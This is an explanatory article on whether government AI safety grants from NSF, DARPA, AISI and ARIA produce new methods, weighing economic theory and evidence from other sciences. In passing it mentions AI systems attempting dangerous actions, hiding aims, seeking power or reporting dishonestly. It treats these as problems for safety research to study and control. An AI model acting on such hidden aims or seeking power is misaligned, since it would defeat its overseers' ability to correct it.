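# Government grants for AI safety research and whether they produce new methods

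## Grants, kinds of safety research and the meaning of "breakthrough"

AI safety research is technical work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliable, understandable, secure and faithful to what people intend. AI companies do much of it themselves. Governments also pay for some of it, by running research institutes and by giving grants to outside researchers, mostly at universities and non-profit organisations. Whether these grants produce new safety methods or mainly improve existing ones depends on what counts as new and on what would have happened without the money.

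Funders have no agreed definition of AI safety research. The US National Science Foundation's (NSF) 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, invited work on systems that stay safe in extreme conditions, on monitoring systems for odd behaviour, and on inspecting the internal logic of trained models. NSF excluded proposals that would make a system safer only by making it more accurate, as well as research on defending systems against attackers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does fund research on such defences. According to AISI's *Grants*, its Challenge Fund supports research on cyber-attacks, misuse and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. American and British counts of safety grants may therefore not cover quite the same kinds of research.

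Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. In *Our priority research areas*, AISI asks applicants how to design systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, and how to prevent such actions even when a system attempts them. Researchers usually call this prevention work "control".

### The public bodies

NSF funds basic research across most of the sciences. NSF's *Super Intelligence* puts the agency's spending on AI of every kind at over $700 million a year. Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, NSF now calls AI "super intelligence". DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, pays companies and universities to attempt risky technical projects for the US military. Its programme managers choose the projects, steer them and can stop them. AISI, a directorate of the UK's science and technology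 department, gives grants and does its own research on advanced AI. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, gives its programme directors a similar role to DARPA's managers. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams in its Safeguarded AI programme who work on formal verification (proving mathematically that software meets its specification), among other things. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), tests AI models and helps industry write voluntary standards.

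### What makes a grant a grant

Governments can fund research in several ways, which differ in who decides what the researchers do and who gets the result. The U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* requires a federal agency to use a procurement contract when its main purpose is to acquire property or services for the government's direct use. When the agency mainly wants to support or stimulate a public purpose, it must use a grant if it does not expect to be substantially involved in the work and a cooperative agreement if it does.

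If a government department pays a firm to test a particular chatbot and hand over the results, that is a contract. NSF funding for a professor to look for better ways of testing chatbots and publish whatever they find is a grant.

What research money produces depends less on its legal form than on how much the funder dictates. In the broad sense, a grant is money for research whose result the funder does not own or specify in detail. This includes cooperative agreements and some DARPA projects that are legally contracts but leave the method to the researchers. Many cases are borderline. For example, AISI assigns its applicants a "research sponsor" who may stay involved after the award, an arrangement that an American lawyer might well call a cooperative agreement.

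The funder of a prize announces a goal and pays only those who reach it, so the competitors carry the cost of failure. Stone (2026), in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, contrasts grants that let scientists follow their own curiosity with prizes and milestone payments, for which NSF names the objective in advance. Stone, who is performing the duties of NSF's director, sees room for more prizes where NSF can specify an ambitious objective clearly and many paths might lead to it. Much of AI safety fits that condition badly. A judge can easily check whether someone has factored a large number, but it is much harder to write down what would count as showing that a model has no hidden aims.

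Finally, a government can employ the researchers itself. The clearest American case is CAISSI, part of NIST, the standards agency of the US Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties as evaluations, guidance and voluntary agreements with developers, and does not mention grants. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on CAISSI's draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from AI. In-house research gives a government immediate access to expertise, but the researchers answer to whoever runs the government. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described a tiny division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which carried the same Associated Press story, said that CAISSI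 officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. University grantees also depend on government money, but they do not need an agency's permission to publish.

### One grant from call to final report

The Alignment Project, AISI's fund for outside alignment research, is a convenient example because AISI's *How to apply* gives its whole timetable. The first round was open from 30 July to 10 September 2025. Applicants sent an eligibility statement and an expression of interest, which AISI judged on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and whether the team and its budget were likely to deliver. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write a full proposal with their research sponsor. A panel independent of the sponsors assessed the proposals, and each of the fund's backers could also score them by its own criteria. AISI planned to decide between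 5 and 19 November, about fifteen weeks after the launch. UK ministers announced the first grants on 20 February 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

Most of the selection happened at the first stage, for which the timetable allowed one week. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, of which 101 reached the second stage and 60 received funding. At most about one in eight applications passed the first stage, and about six in ten of those passed the second.

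Winners sign a standard agreement that AISI does not negotiate, and start within two weeks. AISI pays them monthly in arrears if they report on agreed milestones. They also submit a final evaluation report, and AISI checks whether they achieved the agreed outcomes. Most projects should last 6 to 24 months, with one year as the default. The 2025 grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

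NSF works more slowly and on a far larger scale. It gives applicants at least 90 days to write a proposal, tries to decide within six months, and generally takes up to another 30 days to issue an award to a university, so the whole process can easily last ten months. A programme officer, who is a scientist, engineer or educator on NSF's staff, sends the proposal to outside experts, who judge its intellectual merit and its broader impacts on society. The officer weighs their reviews against the rest of the portfolio and recommends a decision to the division director. A proposal can be rejected despite top marks from every reviewer, or funded without them.

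NSF proposals now get fewer outside reviews. After a 43-day government shutdown and heavy staff losses, NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025) lowered the minimum from three reviews to two and let programme officers recommend awards without a panel discussion. NSF made 8,377 new awards from 43,532 proposals, or about one in five, according to Monmouth University, which cites NSF's financial report for 2025.

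NSF awards also last longer. The 2023 safety call offered up to three years for smaller projects and up to four for larger ones. A team that won a four-year award will finish in 2027 or later, several generations of models after the ones it had in mind when it applied. NSF's general computing call, *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)*, also allows four years. In August 2026 NSF announced a mix of long awards and rapid short-term grants, and Stone wants the long ones to run for five years or more.

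### New methods, refinement and theory

A new method is a technique that does something no existing technique does. Learning from human preferences was a new method when it first appeared. Designers who wanted a machine to learn by trial and error normally had to write a formula for success, but nobody knew how to write one for, say, a helpful answer. Researchers instead showed people pairs of attempts and asked which was better. They trained a separate model to predict those choices and used its predictions as the score the machine learned to raise.

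Refinement makes an existing technique cheaper, more reliable or usable on larger systems. The original form of preference training needs the second model and a round of trial-and-error learning, which is slow and easily goes wrong. A later technique skips both and trains the main model directly on the recorded human choices. It has the same goal and uses the same data, but needs less computing.

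Theoretical work consists of definitions, proofs and models that explain when a technique works or fails. For example, one problem is how to use one AI system to check another when the work is too long for a person to read. Suppose two systems carry out the same million-step calculation and report different answers. A judge can ask each for its result at the halfway point. If those results match, the systems first differ in the second half, and otherwise they first differ in the first half. Twenty rounds of halving leave a single step, which the judge can check by hand. One can prove that the judge always finds the right answer if at least one system is honest and the work can be broken into steps like these. The proof gives precise conditions under which checking can work, which experimenters can then test, but it doesn't show how to train an honest system.

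The boundaries between these kinds of work are blurry. A refinement that cuts the cost of a technique a thousandfold may let developers do something they could never have afforded before, which makes it look more like a new method. AISI orders its own research areas roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical rather than sorting them into separate categories. It also asks for proposals that go beyond incremental improvements to existing work, so applicants have a reason not to describe their plans as refinements, even when they are. The finished work is therefore a better guide than the proposal to what kind of research it is.

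### A test for breakthroughs

Funders use the word "breakthrough" freely and seldom define it. It can mean a result that lets developers do or justify something about safety that they could not before, and that others adopt. To apply this to a particular result, one can ask whether it meets three conditions:

1. It works where nothing worked before.
2. Developers use it on frontier models, the most capable models of their time, or rely on it in assurance, meaning the evidence that a system is safe enough to use.
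3. It goes on working as models become stronger.

In its 2023 call, NSF set itself a standard close to the second condition. It would consider the programme a success if developers of future systems could explain informally why those systems were safe to deploy and back the explanation with rigorous evidence. This standard is demanding because it depends on what developers can do rather than on how many papers the grantees publish.

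The third condition is needed because a method that works on today's models may fail on later ones. AISI thinks current methods of training and controlling AI are likely to be insufficient for future systems. Preference training, for example, relies on people being able to tell which of two answers is better. When a model writes a program that its human judges cannot follow, they may reward whatever looks right. Preference training clearly meets the first two conditions, but it is not yet known whether it meets the third.

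A result can also meet the first condition but neither of the others. Around 2018, researchers found ways to train small image classifiers, such as programs that read handwritten digits, and prove that for most test images no change to the pixels below a fixed size could alter the answer. Most earlier defences had lasted only until someone invented a better attack, so a guarantee against every attack within the limit was a real advance. But these proofs become looser or require more computation as networks grow, and developers do not certify frontier models in this way. Small changes to pixels are also only a small part of what people now fear from a system that writes software and acts on its own. The work may still prove useful, but by the test above it was not a breakthrough in AI safety.

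The test applies to every kind of work. A refinement can pass if it makes a technique usable on frontier models for the first time, and a proof can pass if developers build a method or a safety argument on it, though this may take many years. Nobody can apply the third condition to any of it until stronger models exist. The Alignment Project announced its first grants in February 2026, with a default length of one year, so it is too early to say whether any of them has produced a breakthrough.

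### Did the money cause the result?

A breakthrough by a grantee does not prove that the grant was worth making, because the same person might have done the same work with someone else's money, or a company might have been about to publish the same idea. Economists use the term "additionality" for the share of a funded result that would not have happened without the grant.

AISI's Challenge Fund explicitly requires research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". An applicant's assurance of this is weak evidence, since anyone who wants the money will give it. Rejection also doesn't necessarily end a project, since NSF lets researchers revise and resubmit declined proposals. Researchers submit an average of 2.3 proposals to NSF for every award they receive.

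Additionality also comes in degrees. A grant may bring a result forward by two years, or pay for a larger experiment than the researchers could otherwise have run. In AI safety, most of a grant's value could come from getting a result sooner, because a safety method is of little use if it arrives after the models it was needed for.

Shared funding makes it even harder to work out how much government grants contributed to a result. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic back the Alignment Project alongside the British, Canadian and Australian governments and several philanthropic funders. OpenAI might have funded a successful project anyway, or it might have contributed only because a government was willing to run the competition.

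A grant can thus be wholly responsible for a paper that nobody uses, or pay for a breakthrough that would have happened anyway. The history of a famous safety method can show that it was a breakthrough and who funded it, but seldom what would have happened without that funding. To measure additionality, researchers need a comparison group, such as the 41 applicants who reached the Alignment Project's second stage but did not get a grant. Studies with comparison groups usually count papers, citations or patents, and the number of papers can rise for years without a breakthrough.

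## Economic arguments for and against expecting breakthroughs

Since the late 1950s, economists have argued that private firms spend too little on research, especially basic research. If this holds for AI safety, companies are probably leaving valuable research undone, and some breakthroughs may be achievable with more funding. Whether government grants would produce them is a separate question.

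### Why firms underinvest in research

In a 1959 paper on the economics of basic science, Richard Nelson, an economist at the American research institute RAND, explained what discourages firms from funding basic research. A firm pays for research when it expects to earn back more than it spends. But basic research often turns out to be useful in fields nobody expected, and the firm that paid may sell nothing in those fields. The benefit then goes to others, which economists call a spillover. Nelson expected firms with many different products to do more basic research than specialised ones because they can use more of what they discover, though long delays and the risk of failure discourage even these firms.

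Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, started from the idea that research produces information, and gave three reasons why markets handle information badly:

1. Research is risky, and nobody can fully insure against failure, because a researcher with such insurance would have less reason to succeed.
2. The inventor can capture only part of the benefit. If tests show that a metal resists heat, other researchers will go on to examine similar metals, and no patent office could work out what each of them owes the first team.
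3. Any number of people can use a piece of information once it exists, so the ideal price is close to zero. At that price the inventor earns nothing, and at any higher price some people go without.

Arrow expected the underinvestment to be greatest in basic research, whose output is mainly an ingredient of further research.

Arrow also suggested, tentatively, that markets are biased against major inventions. Suppose an inventor finds a cheaper way to make a product and charges competing manufacturers a royalty on each unit. The manufacturers can go back to the old method, so the price can't rise above the old cost. Suppose, for example, that the old cost is £60 and sales are 100 units minus one for every pound of the price. An invention that saves £10 a unit earns its inventor a £10 royalty on 40 units, or £400. The price doesn't change, so the inventor gets the whole gain. With an invention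 that saves £50 a unit, the most profitable royalty is £45. The price falls to £55, sales rise to 45 units and the inventor earns £2,025, but buyers also gain about £210 that the inventor doesn't receive.

Arrow concluded that governments or other nonprofit bodies need to pay for some research, but this doesn't mean that they will choose it well. Arrow cited his RAND colleague C. J. Hitch's view that governments are themselves biased against risky research. In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, Hitch added that the US Air Force tended to favor the more optimistic proposals, which sometimes led to unrealistic contracts. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, also came to think the original argument was incomplete, because showing that markets do something badly doesn't explain why universities would do it well. Explaining that requires looking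 at how scientists work, including their habit of publishing what they find.

Among free-market critics, the Cato Institute (2020) stresses that war pushed the British and American governments into funding research. The Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government* lists inventions by outsiders and small firms, such as a gyro-compass invented by an art historian. Neither point settles much, because a policy can be sound whatever its origin, and a list of successful inventions leaves out those that nobody could afford to attempt. The list also includes penicillin and insulin, which both owed something to university laboratories.

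### How far the argument holds for AI safety

AI companies have better reasons than most firms to pay for safety research. Their models serve customers in many industries, which should make them more willing to do basic research, by Nelson's reasoning. Those customers also want models that follow instructions. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of "hallucinations", false statements that a model presents as fact. A chatbot that invents a company policy embarrasses the company that uses it, so a developer that solved the problem would gain a large advantage over its rivals. Trout expects competition to lead developers to fund fixes for frequent faults that annoy customers.

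Even here, companies may not capture the full benefit of spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The developer decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates fees with the firms, which can add their own training before they compete for customers. In this model, competition generally drives the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profit. The developer may spend too little, because its fees don't fully reflect what a safer model is worth to the firms. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as unqualified advice, and leaves out catastrophes.

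Companies have much less to gain from preventing rare disasters. Customers can't easily see that one model is slightly less likely than another to cause a catastrophe, so Trout expects little commercial reward for reducing that risk. Most of the harm would also fall on people outside the company. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows that this problem arises even among the companies themselves. If a catastrophe at any of three competing labs would ruin them all, each lab takes into account only about a third of the danger that its own speed adds. Gan's calculation leaves out losses to the public, which would lower that share further.

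The evidence that companies neglect such research is weaker than the theoretical argument. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, and noted that concern for their reputation might lead companies to invest in safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeated the argument that companies lack incentives to prevent harm to third parties. Trout relies partly on news stories about rushed safety tests and partly on a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey shows what researchers think, but they may have overlooked unpublished work, and some would benefit from the extra money.

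In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024. Better use of human feedback accounted for 39% of the papers, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model, for 24%. Only two papers were about building systems that are safe by design, one was about "model organisms" (models deliberately given a fault so that researchers can study it), and none was about the risks of many AI systems interacting. Delaney and colleagues expected these last three areas to progress slowly without outside money. Their count fits the economic theory fairly well, since human feedback makes chatbots more useful and the neglected topics mostly don't. But companies keep some research secret, and a count that ends in July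 2024 is a poor guide to what they neglect now.

Funders make the same argument for their own programmes. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a 2026 guide for university teams in a programme run with NSF and CAISI, describes a gap between commercial AI and the needs of national security. DARPA says problems in this gap are "underfunded and under-explored" because they have no immediate commercial payoff. This is convincing for some of the listed problems, such as stopping an AI agent from leaking secrets between levels of military classification. It is less convincing for others, since any bank that uses AI agents will want to confine them securely and know which software they are running, and interpretability was already the second most common topic in Delaney's count. DARPA's case is stronger for particular versions of these problems than for whole fields.

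### Crowding out and the price of researchers

A grant may replace money that someone else would have spent, which economists call crowding out. A company might drop a project once a university has public money to do it, or a charity might move its money elsewhere. If a £1 million grant leads a company to cut £300,000 from its own research, the public has paid £1 million for £700,000 of extra work.

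Crowding out is less of a worry when public and private research are complements. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of US government support for computing, accepted serious theoretical objections to public funding but argued that society would spend too little on research without it, and that open, exploratory work helps companies by guiding their own research. The same might well be true of AI safety, but twentieth-century computing is only an analogy. Today's AI companies are far richer than a typical safety grantee and could afford to fund most grantees' projects themselves.

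Funders can reduce duplication of company work by choosing topics that companies neglect, as DARPA says it will. Some duplication may still be justified. Delaney and colleagues recommend public support for safety evaluations regardless of how many companies run, since a company that designs its own test may make it too easy. Such a grant pays for an independent check even if it produces no new method.

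More funding can't immediately produce more experienced researchers. If funders raise spending on a field by 20% but the number of qualified people can grow by only 5%, the cost per researcher rises by about 14%, and most of the new money goes into higher pay. Some of the extra researchers may also have left equally useful jobs.

This objection weakens over time, because grants can pay for doctoral students and bring in people from other fields. Researchers also take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, and *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes experts constantly moving between universities and companies. A university loses a researcher when a grantee leaves for a company, but the move may be the quickest way to get a new method into a frontier model. Training takes years, however, so this reply is weaker for more urgent research.

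### Time, computing power and access to models

Grants may be too slow. An NSF award can take ten months to arrive and then run for four years. Gan models a period that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the baseline scenario, this period lasts 18 months if labs work at full speed, and three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A four-year project that began on the first day of the period would finish two and a half years after it ended.

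Gan's numbers are assumptions, several of them taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. But early research has an advantage in the model because safety knowledge accumulates and reduces the danger at every later stage. With Gan's settings, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the later danger to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. A modest result that arrives before the dangerous period can therefore be more useful than a brilliant one that arrives in its last weeks.

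Progress in safety research might even give researchers more time for further work. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can race, slow down or pause while safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe. Evenly matched firms both pause if they are only a little above the safe level, but race if they are far above it. Faster safety progress makes pausing easier to sustain. In the model, safety progress has a fixed rate, so this result supports grants only if they speed up that progress, which is disputed.

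Academics also work at a disadvantage because they can seldom afford to train large models, and companies decide how much access outsiders get to the most capable ones. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that, after accounting for topic, company papers on generative AI had roughly a 9% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, compared with no more than about 2% for academic papers. Citations measure attention rather than usefulness, and a famous company's name attracts attention. Still, the gap is a reason not to expect universities to compete with companies in the areas where companies are strongest.

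How much computing power matters depends on the research. A proof needs hardly any, and Delaney and colleagues note that researchers can improve interpretability techniques without the largest models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) argues that adding dedicated computing power helps relatively little when much safety progress happens without it. For work that needs frontier models, funders can provide access along with money. AI Forge, for example, promises university teams both models and computing power. An academic who has found a method on small models still needs someone to show that it works on large ones.

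### Safety methods that make models more capable

Training on human preferences began as a safety technique and also made chatbots far more helpful. Delaney and colleagues suggest that understanding a model's internal workings may likewise reveal ways to improve it, and that a test for dangerous abilities gives developers a target. A safety grant could therefore help companies build more powerful systems sooner, which is the opposite of what some funders want.

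The objection is strongest for methods that make a model more useful without making it much easier to control. It is weaker for work such as reducing a model's tendency to seek power, which Delaney and colleagues say could limit what the model can do for its owner. The net effect of a method like preference training is hard to judge because no one can observe what would have happened without it. It made models better behaved, but it probably also led millions of people to use them sooner.

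Companies readily adopt a safety method that improves their products, but they would probably have paid for it without a grant. They are less likely to have paid for a method that only reduces a rare risk, and also less likely to use it. This creates a trade-off for grantmakers seeking breakthroughs, which regulation could weaken by requiring companies to use methods that cost them more than they earn.

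### Why a few projects account for most of the value

In research, a few projects tend to produce most of the value. There are good reasons to expect this in AI safety. A project that finds nothing usually loses only what it cost, whereas every developer can use a successful method at little extra expense. Developers also tend to pick the best method available, so one that is nearly as good may be worth almost nothing. Finally, a method must meet several conditions at once, so one that works perfectly but arrives too late is no more useful than one that doesn't work.

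Arrow thought governments could probably do no better than to base research spending on the average return on past research. Skewed returns make that average hard to learn from experience. If one project in a hundred is worth 1,000 units and each of the others is worth 1, the true average is about 11. A funder with 60 such projects has a 55% chance of getting no big success and seeing an average of exactly 1. With one big success the average rises to nearly 18, and with two it exceeds 34. The funder can never see an average near 11, and will probably judge the programme either a waste of money or a great success.

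The same problem affects comparisons with other sciences, where economists have measured average returns. A few very large successes may account for much of a high average, and a small safety programme could easily produce nothing comparable. A first round of grants without a breakthrough is also only weak evidence against a second. For the early stages of research, Arrow advised starting with a wide variety of studies and gradually dropping the less promising ones.

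### An illustrative calculation for 60 projects

The Alignment Project funded 60 projects in its first round, so 60 is a realistic size for a programme. Every other number in this example is invented to show how the arithmetic works.

Suppose each project has a 1% chance of producing something that works where nothing worked before, and that the projects succeed or fail independently. The chance that a given project fails is 0.99, and the chance that all 60 fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 55%. The chance of at least one such breakthrough is:

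1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 45%

A breakthrough may not make a difference. Suppose a programme funds 60 projects, each with a 1% chance of a breakthrough. Suppose also that half of breakthroughs arrive in time, developers adopt 40% of those, and half of the adopted ones would not have happened without the grant. The chance that a given project produces a breakthrough meeting all three conditions is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.1%, and the chance that at least one project does is 1 − 0.999^60, or about 6%.

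This calculation assumes that the three later conditions hold or fail independently for each project. They may instead hold or fail for the whole programme at once. If powerful AI arrives within a year, for example, nearly every project will be too late. In that case, the chance that all three conditions hold is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%, so the programme's chance of producing at least one useful breakthrough is 10% of 45%, or about 4.5%. The expected number of useful breakthroughs is 0.06 under either assumption, but if the conditions are shared, breakthroughs are more likely to come several at a time.

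The result is very sensitive to the first number:

| Chance of a breakthrough per project | At least one breakthrough | At least one that meets all three conditions, judged project by project | The same, if the conditions hold or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 45% | 6% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 95% | 26% | 10% |

These figures can be even lower if the breakthroughs developers adopt are mostly ones that would have happened without a grant. Suppose half of all breakthroughs improve products, and that developers adopt 70% of these but only 20% of them needed a grant. Of the other half, developers adopt just 10%, but 80% needed a grant. Overall, 40% are adopted and half needed the grant, much as before. But only 11% are both adopted and due to the grant, instead of 20%, so the programme's chance falls from about 6% to about 3%.

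Nobody has measured how likely a grant-funded AI safety project is to produce a breakthrough, or what share of breakthroughs would arrive in time, be adopted or depend on the grant. Nobody knows how strongly the projects' outcomes are correlated either. The *Expert Survey* (2025) on AI reliability and security asked whether $10 million over two years would bring substantial improvements in a research area. An area can improve substantially without a breakthrough, so the answers don't give the chance of a breakthrough per project. Studies of past grants can't show what share of breakthroughs will arrive in time, because that depends on how AI develops.

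Nelson's *The Economics of Invention* (1959) stressed how uncertain invention is, but by 2006 Nelson thought that economists, including Arrow and himself, had been too quick to describe this uncertainty with probabilities. Researchers often fail even to imagine what will happen. At Bell Laboratories, William Shockley's team built a semiconductor amplifier that worked differently than they had predicted, which led Shockley to new theory and a Nobel Prize. A funder who assigns a 1% chance to each of 60 proposals is guessing only about outcomes that someone has thought of.

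A programme with a low chance of success can still be a good investment. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of $10 million that US agencies typically place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, giving no weight to future generations. The best level of spending to reduce the risk averaged about 8% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones suggested that a tax on AI chips could fund safety research.

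In about a third of the simulations, however, the best level of spending was zero, because the risk was small or the money did too little to reduce it. Jones had no data on how well such spending works and chose its effectiveness at random, from useless to almost completely effective. If the stakes are as high as Jones assumes, a programme with a 5% chance of a useful breakthrough could be well worth its cost, but a funder would still need evidence that the chance is nearer 5% than zero.

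## What public research money has produced in other sciences

The closest evidence comes from economists who have studied the effects of extra public money on medical, energy and military research. Most of the better studies find that it leads to work that would not otherwise have happened. Their estimates of how much more work it produces vary enormously, partly because some studies follow individual applicants while others follow entire fields or the whole American economy.

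### Comparing applicants near a funding line

Researchers who win grants publish more than researchers who don't. This is weak evidence that grants increase output, because reviewers tend to choose people who were already doing well. Awarding grants by lottery would solve the problem, but agencies rarely agree to that, so economists compare applicants who ranked just above the funding cutoff with those who ranked just below it.

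Suppose an agency ranks 100 proposals and can afford to fund 20. The 1st is probably much better than the 100th, but the 20th and 21st are likely to be about equally good, and the reviewers could easily have ranked them the other way round. If applicants just above the cutoff later do much better than those just below it, the grant is the most likely reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It works only if nobody can move a favoured proposal above the cutoff. It measures the grant's effect only on applicants near the cutoff, and the effect on the top-ranked applicant could be larger or smaller.

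Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, studied every application from 1980 to 2000 for the standard research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of research. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only one additional paper over the next five years, an increase of 7%. This implies that a typical applicant near the funding cutoff would have published about 14 papers without the grant. Jacob and Lefgren think the effect is small because rejected applicants find money elsewhere. The study's main weakness is that it follows only applicants, so it misses a grant's effects on everyone else.

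Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, found much larger effects among small firms. The department holds competitions on narrow topics such as solar-powered desalination. On average 11 firms enter, and one or two win up to $150,000 for about nine months of proof-of-concept work. Officials rank the entrants without knowing how many awards a separate office will make, so they can't easily ensure that a favoured firm wins. Howell had rankings for 5,021 applications made between 1995 and 2013.

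In one statistical model, the winners' later patents collected 2.5 times as many citations as those of firms that narrowly lost. The difference was only about 30% in a second model, which gives less weight to the few firms that had a great many patents. The typical firm had none. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014) found that an award also raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) concluded that the award probably did this by paying for prototypes rather than by convincing investors that the firm was good.

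Each competition had so few entrants that firms ranked next to each other may differ more in quality than the 20th and 21st of 100. Howell checked for this by looking at patents from before the award, and found no jump at the award cutoff. A more serious weakness is that the data don't show whether a firm's patents came from the funded work. Cohen et al. (2026), surveying small-business awards across several agencies, also report direct inventions and wider spillovers from the energy department's awards. Elsewhere the evidence is less clear, and Santoleri et al. note that recent, more rigorous studies of grants to firms have had mixed results.

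### Why one grant can add little when a programme adds a lot

A grant programme can have a large effect overall even if its effect at the funding cutoff is small. For example, ten laboratories might need money, with the government funding the best six and a charity funding the next two. An economist who compared the sixth laboratory with the seventh would find both working normally, and the government grant would seem to have achieved nothing. But if the government stopped funding this research altogether, the charity could still support only two laboratories, and six more would close. The comparison correctly shows that the seventh laboratory lost nothing by being rejected, but it doesn't measure the effect of the whole programme.

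The comparison also leaves out spillovers. If the sixth laboratory publishes a discovery that helps the seventh just as much, both improve and the difference between them stays the same. Comparing neighbours therefore misses more of a result's value when the result is more widely useful.

Extra grants to established researchers may really add less, because these researchers already have staff and equipment and have probably found money for their best ideas. Howell's results fit this. Among firms no more than two years old, winners produced about 12 times as many patents within three years as losers did, while older firms showed no clear gain. Each earlier award from the department reduced the effect of the next one by about 20%. Winners of the first award could also apply for a second of up to $1 million, nearly seven times as much, which at best doubled their patent citations. Even that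 estimate may be too high, because too few firms applied for Howell to compare those just above and just below the cutoff.

### Whole fields of medicine

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) compared research areas instead of applicants in order to include the benefits to others. It made use of an odd NIH rule under which committees organised by scientific subject score proposals, but institutes organised mostly by disease fund them. Each institute funds proposals in order of their rank within their own committees, so whether a proposal is funded depends partly on which others its committee happened to be judging.

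Azoulay and colleagues illustrate this with two areas of cancer research, each with five proposals near the funding cutoff and the same average scores. If every proposal costs $2 million and has an even chance of being funded, the expected funding for each area is $5 million. But because of the ranking rules, one area gets three grants worth $6 million and the other gets two worth $4 million, a difference unrelated to which area is more promising. Azoulay and colleagues added up such windfalls across 14,085 combinations of disease, science and year to see what happened in areas that received more money than expected. Their data cover 153,076 grants made from 1980 to 2005, and patents up to 2012.

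An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to about 2.7 more patents by private companies, or one for every two or three grants. This count includes all company patents in the area, whether or not they cite NIH research, so the increase is good evidence that public money did not completely displace company money, at least in medicine. At least half of the extra patents were mainly for a disease other than the one the money was meant for, so a study of only the intended disease would have missed them.

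The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from about zero to more than five patents. A simpler method that doesn't rely on windfalls gave a more precise estimate of 3.6 patents, but it is more open to bias because NIH and companies may both put money into areas that look promising.

Patents also vary greatly in importance. Azoulay and colleagues estimate that $10 million of NIH funding leads to about 0.054 additional patents on approved drugs. An approved drug has about eight patents on average, so if each patent matters equally, this comes to one new drug per roughly $1.5 billion. When they counted drugs directly, they got a similar figure, but it was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

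In 2025, Azoulay, Li, Sampat and Matt Clancy asked what medicine would have lost if NIH had been 40% smaller. They used old review scores to identify the grants that a smaller NIH would probably not have made. More than half of the recently approved drugs they examined had patents citing research from those grants. The number of drugs that would not exist without the grants may be smaller, because a patent can cite background reading and some of the researchers would have found other funders, as Jacob and Lefgren's results suggest.

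Private money may also fund a different kind of research. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER overview by Howell, describes a study of people employed on grants at 22 American universities. When federal funding in their area fell, researchers published less, especially basic and highly cited work, and their chance of founding a high-tech start-up nearly halved. Yet their chance of being named as an inventor on a patent doubled, so patents alone would have made the cuts look good for innovation. Companies probably replaced some of the federal money and claimed the results, whereas federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish their results or start a firm.

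### Wartime contracts

Most of these studies deal with modest changes to existing programmes, but *America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) examines what happened when the US government began funding outside research on a huge scale. Before the Second World War, it had paid for very little such research except in agriculture. Between 1940 and 1945, the Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in today's money. At the peak, the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

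Gross and Sampat divided the country into combinations of county and technology, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where much of the radar research took place. They compared places by how many of their patents in the 1940s came from the wartime contracts. Before the war, heavily funded and unfunded places had followed similar trends. By 1970, the most heavily funded were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than the unfunded ones. In Middlesex, electronics patents rose nearly 30-fold during the war, fell almost to their old level, and by 1960 had climbed to ten times that level.

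Later government money and the inventors who had worked on the contracts explain little of this growth, which came mainly from other companies that moved in or started up nearby. A comparison of individual applicants would miss this kind of effect, because most of the people who benefited never applied for funding.

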